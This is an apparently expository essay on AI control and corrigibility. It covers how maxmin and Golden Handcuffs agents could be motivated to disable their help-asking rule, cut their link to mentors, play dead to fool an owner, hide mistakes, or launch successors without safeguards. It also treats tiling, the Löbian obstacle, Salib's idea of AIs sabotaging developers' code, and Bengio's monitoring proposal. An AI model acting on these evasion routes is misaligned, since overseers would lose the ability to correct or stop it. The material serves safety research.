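In the morning, the robot finds something under the cloth. It updates each model by Bayes' rule, and the probability of a pot becomes b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. Acting now guarantees 0, while asking still guarantees 1/3, so the robot asks. It could have worked this out the evening before.

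The reversal happens because the possibility of an empty counter protected the plan to act. If pots were rare, empty counters had to be common, so the two unknowns cancelled out. They no longer do once the robot knows that the counter isn't empty.

If the robot could edit itself in the evening, it would therefore disable its rule for asking in the morning. The edit raises its guarantee from 1/3 to 2/3, so it would give up any amount less than 1/3 to make it. The edit would turn out badly if b is really 0, because every object under the cloth is then a vase. The robot accepts that risk in the evening because, in the same model, the counter is empty on the other two thirds of mornings.

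But the same reasoning can favour asking. If we swap the vase and the pot, the pot has the known probability of 1/3. In the evening, planning to ask guarantees 2/3 and planning to act guarantees 1/3. In the morning, acting guarantees 1/3 and asking guarantees nothing. The robot would therefore add a rule in the evening that forces it to ask in the morning. Dynamic inconsistency gives the agent a motive to bind itself, but whether this leads to more asking or less depends on the problem.

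### A single belief that supports the same plan

The robot could also make sure it carries out its plan by replacing its many models with one. Suppose the new version assigns a probability of 1/3 to a vase, 1/2 to a pot and 1/6 to an empty counter. In the evening, it values acting at 2/3 and asking at 1/2. In the morning, it thinks the object is a pot with probability 0.6, so it still prefers to act and carries out the plan without anyone having to bind it.

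The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games between two opponents, explains why such a belief exists. Imagine that the agent chooses a plan and an adversary chooses the model. If both can randomize, and there are only finitely many plans and models to choose from, the order in which they choose doesn't matter:

max over plans of (min over beliefs of value) = min over beliefs of (max over plans of value).

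Cohen and Hutter note this connection, since their agent behaves as though it believed in an adversary. In the kitchen example, suppose the adversary picks b first. The robot then chooses the better of acting, worth 2/3, and asking, worth 1 − b. It therefore gets at least 2/3, and the adversary can hold it to exactly 2/3 by picking any b from 1/3 to 2/3. Acting is the best plan for each of those beliefs, though it ties with asking at b = 1/3.

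So whenever the theorem applies, an ordinary agent with a suitable single belief would find the maxmin agent's committed plan at least as good as any other. Turning into that agent is ideal from the evening robot's point of view, because the change keeps the guarantee of 2/3 and ends the conflict with its morning self. Its designers could truthfully call the new version precise, and could call it as cautious as the old one if they measured caution by the worst case at the outset. But the new version no longer asks for help, because it has only one model and there can be no disagreement between models.

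Omohundro gives a general reason to expect edits like this. An agent with conflicting preferences can lose resources for nothing, and a self-improving agent will look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. For example, someone could charge the robot 0.1 in the evening to disable its rule for asking, then another 0.1 in the morning to restore it. The robot would accept both offers, because each seems to improve its guarantee by 1/3. It would then ask for help, as it would have done without paying. According to Omohundro, removing all such weaknesses leads to an agent that maximizes expected utility under a single set of probabilities.

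The right belief for this substitution depends on the problem, so the one that suits this kitchen could be wrong for the swapped version. To replace all its models permanently, the agent would have to treat its whole future as one problem and solve it in advance.

The theorem also requires randomized plans, which Cohen and Hutter leave out of their agent's maximization. Suppose one model gives a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, another gives the reverse, and both give 0.4 for waiting. A pessimistic (maxmin) agent that can't randomize waits, because either turn could earn 0. A precise agent, which has a single belief about how likely each model is, can't copy this caution, because at least one turn always has an expected value of 0.5 or more. If the pessimistic agent could randomize, however, it would stop waiting too, because picking a turn with a fair coin has an expected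 value of 0.5 under either model.

### Ways to remove the conflict

Decision theorists have known about this conflict for decades, and their remedies differ in how they affect the agent's rule for asking. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) describes a choice between relaxing dynamic consistency and relaxing consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen should affect a decision.

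Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that, under their other assumptions, a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of models is rectangular and it updates each model separately by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one model's belief about the next observation with another's belief about what follows.

The robot's original set isn't rectangular. It contains a model in which something is certain to be on the counter, and another in which any object on the counter is certain to be a vase, but no model in which both are true. The smallest rectangular set that includes the original models adds this combination. With the larger set, the robot calculates in the evening that acting guarantees 0, because a vase is certain in the added model, and that asking guarantees 1/3. It prefers asking both in the evening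 and in the morning, so it has no reason to disable the rule.

This consistency has drawbacks. The robot knew that the probability of a vase was 1/3, but its new set allows anything from 1/9 to 1. It has also given up a plan that actually guaranteed 2/3. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that a theory without it must say how an agent resolves conflicts between its preferences at different times.

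Their approach also assumes that information arrives in a fixed order. If the robot might feel an object's weight before learning whether the counter is empty, it could need a different set. The approach would be hard to apply to an agent that keeps finding new ways to gather information. It also doesn't always favour asking, since in the swapped version of the problem the rectangular set makes the robot prefer to act at both times.

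Another remedy is consistent planning, an idea that goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s and that Siniscalchi (2011) analyses in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*. The agent predicts what it will choose at each later point and considers only plans that it would carry out. In the evening, the robot knows that it will ask in the morning, so it drops the plan to act and settles for a guarantee of 1/3.

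Siniscalchi starts from the agent's preferences over whole decision trees, which gives clear predictions of its behaviour even when its preferences conflict. The agent still has a motive to end the conflict, however. If one branch of the tree lets the robot delete its rule for asking, a robot that plans this way will choose that branch, because it knows exactly what the rule will make it do. A naive robot would see no need for the edit, because it would expect to follow its original plan anyway.

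A robot with foresight could also avoid asking in a less conspicuous way, by committing itself to shoving whatever may be on the counter without checking first. This guarantees 2/3, and the robot never reaches a point where it would want to ask. It keeps its rule for asking but avoids the information that would trigger it.

In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed ways of updating that relax consequentialism so that the agent keeps to its original plan. The agent chooses which models to keep partly based on that plan. For acting to look at least as good as asking in the morning, the robot has to drop every model in which the pot's probability is below 1/6. In those models, the probability that the object under the cloth is a vase is above 2/3, so the robot discards exactly the models in which shoving it looks worst. This removes the motive for a self-edit, but also the request for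 help. In the swapped problem, the same approach would preserve the request.

In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that treating Ellsberg-style choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. The robot that shoves without checking avoids free information in this way. On their view, designers might do better to give an agent one probability distribution from the start.

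Their criticism is strongest against the maxmin rule as a theory of rational preference. A designer may want a robot to ask when its models disagree, even if a perfectly rational agent wouldn't. The criticism still matters for safety, because a capable agent could notice the same oddities in itself and correct them in ways its designers wouldn't like.

### What the pessimistic agent leaves out

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses none of these remedies. It solves the maxmin problem again at every step and takes only the first action of the resulting plan. It calculates the values it compares as if it will follow its current plan forever, so they leave out both its later changes of plan and the mentor's later takeovers.

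In the kitchen, the agent would therefore plan to shove the object and count on a guarantee of 2/3. In the morning, the guarantee for shoving would be 0, so the zero condition would pass the decision to the mentor. The evening calculation doesn't include this handover, so disabling the rule for asking wouldn't improve its result. The agent doesn't detect the inconsistency, so it has no reason to fix it.

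The size of the plausible set affects whether there is an inconsistency. Suppose the agent has three equally weighted models, in which the pot's probability is 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Finding something under the cloth changes their weights to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A more pessimistic agent, with β = 0.95, keeps all three models in the set and asks, which departs from its evening plan. With β = 0.8, the first model drops out. Acting then has a worst-case value of 1/2, so the agent will usually keep to its plan.

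The pessimistic agent overlooks its own later behaviour, so it resembles the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues, which is indifferent to changing itself. Indifference is weak protection, since a trivial benefit can be enough to make the agent change itself. An indifferent robot might, for example, cut its connection to the mentor to save a little battery power.

The pessimistic agent's tendency to avoid unprecedented events gives it some further protection. Disabling the rule is such an event if nobody has done it before. If the safety theorem covers that event, a high enough β probably makes the edit's guaranteed value 0, so even an agent that foresaw that it would change its mind in the morning would keep the rule.

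This protection may end once a developer has switched the rule off for maintenance without anything bad happening. It also wouldn't stop a robot with foresight from choosing not to check the counter if it had often skipped such checks before.

### Why Golden Handcuffs ignores the mentor

The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids the Ellsberg conflict because it averages over all its models. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with approaches that maximize the worst-case expected value across several priors. If an agent uses a single mixture of models and ordinary Bayesian updating, the plan that was best before it saw new evidence is still best afterward.

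However, a different conflict remains, between the part of the agent that maximizes value and the rule that overrides it. The optimizing part follows the best policy according to its own beliefs, so by its own estimate no mentor can do better. If it took future takeovers into account, it could only see them as a loss or as making no difference. (In the off-switch game, the robot gained by waiting because the human knew something it didn't. Here the mentors are policies that respond to the same history the agent sees.)

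Suppose the coffee robot expects to earn 0.7 a day when it works alone and 0.5 when a mentor is in charge, which will be half the time. Cutting its line to the mentors would prevent them from taking over but lower its earnings by 0.05 a day. If the robot accounts for the mentors taking over, it expects 0.6 with the line intact and 0.65 without it, so it cuts the line. If it assumes it will never hand over control, it expects 0.7 with the line intact, so it has no reason to cut the line and earn 0.65.

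Ebtekar and Cohen designed their agent to reason in the second way. It usually follows a policy that would be optimal if no mentor ever took over, which removes one motive to resist a takeover. The agent could still have other reasons to cut the line, such as saving electricity, and as with the pessimistic agent, its fear of novelty has to stop it from acting on them.

The false assumption can also lead to bad plans. Around step 1,000, the agent has a 10% chance at each step of coming under a mentor's control for a period. A plan that needs ten uninterrupted steps therefore has about a 35% chance of being completed, but the agent treats completion as certain. The robot carrying a full pot of coffee along a crowded shelf won't allow for a mentor having to take over halfway.

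A practical version might also lose the assumption by accident. If a neural network learned its value estimates from the rewards that actually followed each situation, its training data would include periods when a mentor was in control. It could then learn that some situations lead to takeovers and lower rewards, and start avoiding them. To prevent this, developers would have to train it to estimate the rewards it would have received if it had stayed in control.

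### The "play dead" problem

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with an earlier approach to making agents accept shutdown. In that approach, the agent acts only while a shutdown signal is off, and it plans on the false assumption that the signal will stay off forever. Under this assumption the shutdown button does nothing, so the agent has no direct reason to interfere with it.

The trouble arises because the people around the robot know that the button works. Suppose the robot learns that its owner expects it to stop when she presses the button and would scrap it if it didn't. The robot believes that it would keep going after she pressed the button and that she would notice, so it plans to "play dead", standing still to make her think the button has worked.

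The robot would get less reward if it played dead, so it has a reason to stop her from wanting to press the button, by persuading her or by gaining power over her. It again has a motive to resist, even though it still believes that the button itself is harmless.

Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but do not prove, that their agent will be more robust, because a drop in its own predicted value triggers the handover to a mentor and nobody has to press a button. If something unexpected goes wrong, the mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down.

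People's expectations might still give the robot a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose the owner scraps any robot that keeps working when it should have called a mentor. A Golden Handcuffs robot makes predictions as if it will keep working, so it may predict that she will scrap it. If it expects zero reward after that, its predicted value is about 0, which is above the −1 that triggers a handover, so this prediction would not make it call a mentor. Its fear of novelty would prevent a first attempt to hide a mistake from her only if a short enough program could recognize the attempt as one.

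## Would its successors keep the rule?

An agent can keep its rule for asking for help and still do harm through a second agent that has no such rule. Ebtekar and Cohen admit this gap in the Golden Handcuffs design and leave it to future work to find ways of preventing unsafe successors.

The agent may even have a motive to build a successor without the handcuffs. When the coffee robot considered cutting its own line to the mentors, it expected to earn 0.7 a day with the line intact, because it plans as if it will never hand over control. That false assumption applies only to the robot itself. Suppose the robot is about to build a replacement, and its reward depends on how much coffee the kitchen produces, whoever makes it. The replacement is part of the world the robot predicts, so the robot may correctly predict that a replacement with handcuffs would spend half its time under a mentor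 and earn 0.6 a day. A replacement without them would earn 0.7, so the robot would prefer to build that one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) is an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. It describes such an agent's future self as just another part of its environment. Golden Handcuffs works by treating the agent's future self as special, so its protection does not carry over to other things the agent builds.

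Agents with a shutdown button have a similar problem. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky wanted an agent that would pass its shutdown behaviour to any new subsystems it created. An agent that plans on the false assumption that nobody will ever press the button has no direct reason to do this. It expects a connection to the button to be useless, so it will build subsystems without one if that saves a little wire.

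### Is launching a successor an unprecedented event?

The agent might still avoid launching such a successor, because it is wary of novelty and nobody has launched one before. Let E be the event that the agent starts a program that will not defer to mentors. The guarantee covers E only if some program can recognize E from the agent's history, however large L is. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that can do this.

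The history may not contain enough information about the successor. If the robot writes its successor line by line, the code is recorded in its actions, but if it starts a program from a web link, the history may contain only the link.

Even with the full code, no test can tell for every program whether it will keep the rule. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given behavioural property, unless every program has it or none does. Suppose a successor defers to its mentor while searching in the background for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and drops its rule for asking if it finds one. To tell whether this successor will always defer, a test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. Someone could write a similar successor for any other mathematical search.

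The event "the agent starts a program that will not defer" is therefore undecidable. Ebtekar and Cohen set K(E) to infinity for undecidable events, so no value of L is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

Rice's theorem does not rule out tests that are less exact, and several of these would be decidable:

- A test could simulate each new program for a million steps and flag it if it fails to defer. It would miss a program that waits for step 1,000,001.
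- A test could flag every new program. It would catch every unsafe successor, but the agent would also have to call a mentor before it started the dishwasher's timer.
- A test could flag every program that comes without a formal proof that it will defer. A computer can check a proof mechanically, so the event is decidable. Many harmless programs would have no such proof, however, and somebody would have to find one for each successor worth building.

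The agent could also cause a launch indirectly, for example by emailing the code to someone who is likely to run it. Cohen's warning about delayed effects applies here too. For a Golden Handcuffs agent, the test would need a way to predict what people do with emails, which would make the test longer. If that added 1,000 bits, L would have to be 2^1,000 times as large.

Timing is another difficulty, because both theorems limit only the agent's own actions. Once a successor is running, the original agent learns what the successor does through observations. If the successor breaks a vase, the original may respond to this new event by deferring to a mentor, as its designers intended, but the successor will keep acting.

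One important strength of the guarantee is that it covers all sufficiently simple events at once, so designers don't have to think of the right test. To escape it, a successor's launch would have to look ordinary under every short test, such as whether the successor is the largest program so far, the first with access to the motors, or the first copy of the agent with some code missing. In a kitchen, almost any new agent would stand out on at least one of these tests. In an AI laboratory, where people start training runs every day, a successor could look much like earlier ones. The difference between one that defers and one that doesn't might lie only in billions of numerical weights.

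### How precedent wears off

A mentor's launches also weaken the protection. In the 2020 design, one launch followed by an ordinary reward ends the protection that comes from μ_E. If a developer runs a version of the robot without its rule in a sealed test, and the robot then gets its usual reward for coffee, it learns that it can survive such a launch. It will still hesitate if a later launch is new in some other way, such as running the program outside the test, provided that its models include a world that goes wrong at that point.

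Golden Handcuffs loses its protection more slowly. Under Corollary 6, the number of occurrences reserved for mentors grows with L·2^(−K(E)−C), the right-hand side of the inequality. If this value is 1,000, the guarantee reserves the first 36 occurrences for mentors.

That may be plenty for broken vases, but not for an event as common as starting a program. If mentors start one new program a minute, the protection lasts as follows:

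| L·2^(−K(E)−C) | Occurrences reserved for mentors | Time until the guarantee stops binding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 36 minutes |
| 1 million | about 6,300 | about 4.4 days |
| 1 billion | about 2.2 million | about 4.3 years |

Designers can move down the table by raising L, but each row multiplies L by 1,000, and with it the limit on how often the agent may call a mentor for safety. The agent won't necessarily launch anything once the guarantee ends. It may still have good reasons not to, based on its models, and a rarer event that includes the launch may still be protected. But designers can no longer rely on the theorem for the launch itself.

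The crude test "any new program is started" therefore blocks harmless work at first, and after enough harmless work it stops blocking anything. A finer test weakens more slowly because mentors cause the event less often, but finer tests are usually longer, so they start with a smaller right-hand side.

### Mentors who cannot assess what they launch

An agent that respects precedent lets its mentor decide whether to launch a successor. Cohen and Hutter wanted a mentor who only has to act safely and doesn't need to recognize every danger. Much of that advantage disappears here, because launching a successor is safe only if its program is safe, and the mentor may be unable to tell.

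A small chance of error can add up over many generations. Suppose that each time the mentor launches a successor, there is a 1% chance that it unknowingly launches one without the rule, and that later generations never restore a lost rule. The rule then has a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and a 37% chance of surviving 100. The real chance of error may also rise as successors become harder to understand.

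The mentor could refuse to launch anything it can't assess. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event. With a large enough L, the agent then never takes such an action either, so it would refuse too. But human mentors are not short programs, and a mentor who rejects every successor too complex to check would block most of the improvements their organization wants.

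The mentor could guard against some failures by running the successor under supervision for a year before giving it more freedom. But a successor could still pass this probation if it stops following the rule only under unusual conditions, or if it can predict when the year ends and follows the rule until then.

### Proving that a successor is safe

If the mentor can't judge the successor, the original agent might try to prove that the successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to the hope that each agent will build another with the same safe properties, as one tile follows another across a floor.

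They required any solution to respect what they called the Vingean principle, that the first agent can't be assumed to know exactly what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a 2015 paper about this kind of reasoning, *Vingean Reflection*.

Suppose the coffee robot acts only when it can prove, from a fixed list of axioms T, that its action is safe. It wants to launch a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It might reason like this:

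1. Whatever the successor does, it will first have proved from T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The robot can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It must prove the second step from T, even though that step looks obvious. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The robot can therefore take the second step only for actions that it has already proved safe on its own. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, means that the robot still has to predict the successor in detail.

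Adding an axiom that whatever T proves is true lets the robot trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor lacks the axiom, so it can't trust a successor of its own that also uses T. With ten layers of added axioms, the robot could start a chain of ten trusted successors, each with weaker axioms than the one before. An axiom that the whole system, including the axiom itself, proves only truths would not prevent this weakening safely, because by Löb's theorem the system could then prove anything, including that every action is safe.

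An agent that launches successors only with a proof that they will defer faces the same obstacle. An ordinary proof might be enough if a successor never builds successors of its own, but one that builds them by the same rule needs to trust the proofs it will find later, and the original agent must be able to justify that trust in advance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to their work, describes both as infinite sequences of agents in which each can provably justify activating the next. Every agent's deductive power is at or above a level fixed at the start.

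The same response points out that the problem is easier if the second agent may only think, while the first still decides what to do. Designers of a machine that edits itself could apply this by limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite and putting the rule for asking in the protected part. But as Omohundro warned, an agent might still build its way around such a barrier.

The obstacle affects more than one style of proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics of knowledge or belief that become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency. They could help an agent trust its own conclusions, but they don't give it a reason to keep deferring to others.

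### Trust without proof

Most real agents will reason with probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*. They define trust as not wanting to interfere, so an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time.

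Demski and colleagues' results concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if success depends only on its behaviour, because for every policy that includes self-edits, there is one with the same outward behaviour and no self-edits. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict.

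Demski and colleagues prove a similar result for the other version, in which the agent chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. This proof needs strong assumptions. Each self-edit may change the agent's response to only one observation, and it must not force further self-edits. The agent must also not underestimate the value of its later choice, even though it doesn't know what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

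Later work has made only modest progress. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online note, argues that an error in this estimate weakens the conclusion by at most the size of the error. If the robot could be wrong by 0.02, for example, it would never expect to gain more than 0.02 from an edit. The note adds that tiling would still require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every possible edit at once.

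These theorems would not yet protect a rule for asking for help. They cover only agents that maximize expected utility with a single prior, which excludes the maxmin agent. They also assume that success depends only on behaviour, and the Golden Handcuffs agent would break this assumption if takeovers by its mentor counted as part of the world. The mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value is low, whatever the agent was about to do. If the agent edited itself to report a higher value, it could choose exactly the same actions and avoid every takeover for safety.

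An agent that doesn't strictly prefer an edit may be indifferent to it, and the tiny savings that worried the designers in the kitchen could then lead it to make the edit. Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property is unlikely to tile in isolation. Any other property the argument relies on has to last as well. A proof that the robot keeps asking for help would therefore need to cover the rest of the design, including how the robot forms beliefs.

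The agent may not be able to learn from experience whether to keep the rule. If an edit changes the agent permanently, the agent can't observe all the consequences in any finite time, so it can't learn whether edits of that kind are good. If a rule matters only in rare emergencies, the agent may learn nothing about its value from even a long trial.

Demski has since turned to a case closer to present-day AI development. His profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS's *Abram Demski*), describes a model with two reasoners, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI. He wants to know when the first should trust the second, which is essentially the problem the mentor faces with the agent's successors.

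### Would an AI refuse to build a successor?

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems will have their own reasons to avoid building better versions of themselves. An AI that creates a more capable agent faces the same danger people do when they create AI, because the new agent may have different goals and be better at achieving them.

His example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a successor that is rewarded only for the paper clips the successor makes itself, it has created a stronger rival for the same metal. It might instead train the successor with the same reward code it was trained with, but training may still teach the successor a different goal. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, while the second might discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting. The successor would then be a disaster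 by the first AI's goals, even though it scored better on the reward they share.

Such shifts have already happened in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a world where keys were scarce. When it moved to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

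Salib thinks noticing this danger is easier than self-improvement, which in turn is easier than aligning a successor. If AI systems acquire these abilities in order of difficulty, each will see the danger before it can improve itself, then hold back until it has solved alignment. He predicts that AI ability will level off at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Three of the six possible orderings of these abilities would lead to immediate and unlimited self-improvement. In all three, the AI solves alignment earlier than expected. Salib argues that if this were likely, people would probably find alignment easy too, or AI systems would become aligned without special effort.

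In a shorter version of the argument, Salib notes that an AI that has learned a new goal would not want to return to its old one. So an AI could not safely try out an improvement and then undo it if it went wrong.

The opposite view appears in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the page, AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that general incentive but thinks the risk of losing the goal can outweigh it.

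For an agent that asks for help, the more important problem is that Salib's argument protects its goals but not a rule that sits outside them. Ebtekar and Cohen worry about a copy of the agent without its constraints. Such a copy needs no retraining, so it has little opportunity to learn a new goal. Salib warns that exact copies could become rivals if each values only its own achievements, or that a large number of them could behave in ways none intended. Neither warning gives the coffee robot much reason to avoid building one replacement that makes the same coffee with no mentor. If an AI did solve alignment, it would align its successors to itself, and it could leave out the rule for asking as an unnecessary hindrance.

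The reluctance that Salib predicts could even lead AI systems to act against their mentors. He suggests that the systems might work together to stop people from improving AI, by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. He presents this as a possible benefit, because it could prevent people from building a superintelligence. But an AI that sabotages its developers' work is no longer deferring to them, and it might sabotage a more cautious successor.

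AI systems may also build successors because people use them to, rather than for their own reasons. Salib acknowledges that people could advance capabilities directly, and they already use AI to do so. The 2026 survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* describes language models that train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. It also cites an essay in which Anthropic describes a shift from people writing all the code before 2023 to agents now delegating work to other agents.

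In that setting, how successors are selected may matter more than what any agent prefers. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes coding agents that edit their own code and grow a family tree of versions, usually favouring those with higher benchmark scores. The paper reports that a version's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The score could be an equally poor guide to caution. If asking for help lowers a version's score by two points, a search that selects only on score will favour a version that never asks, even if no agent in the tree wanted to remove the rule.

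### Research by a predictor without goals

In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) treats that danger as a reason to keep agents out of AI research. Companies plan to use their most advanced systems to speed up their research. He warns that if those systems are deceptive agents with a goal of preserving themselves, they might give the next generation backdoors that people can't detect. He wants AI to do such research only if it is trustworthy and has no goals of its own.

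Bengio's candidate is the Scientist AI, the predictor behind the guardrail that compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. He compares current training to training an actor, who learns to imitate people or to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the training data would record as true only that the applicant said it. The system would look for the most likely explanation, which might be sincere agreement or a wish to get the job.

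The same predictor could check actions that other agents propose. Bengio notes that today's monitors are weaker than the systems they watch, so powerful agents will eventually get past them. A state-of-the-art agent used as a monitor might itself deceive people and help the agents it is supposed to watch. Predicting whether an action will cause harm requires a good understanding of the world, but no goals.

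When judging successors, a predictor that estimates the chance of harm has an advantage over a test that must give a definite answer. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it will defer. A predictor can instead estimate, for example, a 3% chance that a particular successor will cause serious harm, and leave the decision to a threshold or a person. It could also give a high estimate for a successor whose code it can't understand. The mentor would then have an estimate to rely on instead of having to guess or refuse.

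The estimate still has to be right. A predictor trained on the behaviour of past systems may have little evidence about a successor unlike any of them, and if every plausible model misses the danger, it will confidently give a low estimate. The guardrail's difficulty with many small risks also applies here, because designing a successor might take thousands of answers that each pass the check, with none containing the whole design.

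It also isn't obvious, as Bengio says, that anyone can build a capable predictor without an agent hidden inside it. If someone does, people could still use it as a component of an agent, and Bengio suggests that non-agentic systems could be building blocks for safe agents. A developer could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and automatically carrying out the answer. That agent would ask for help only if the developer had added a rule telling it to.
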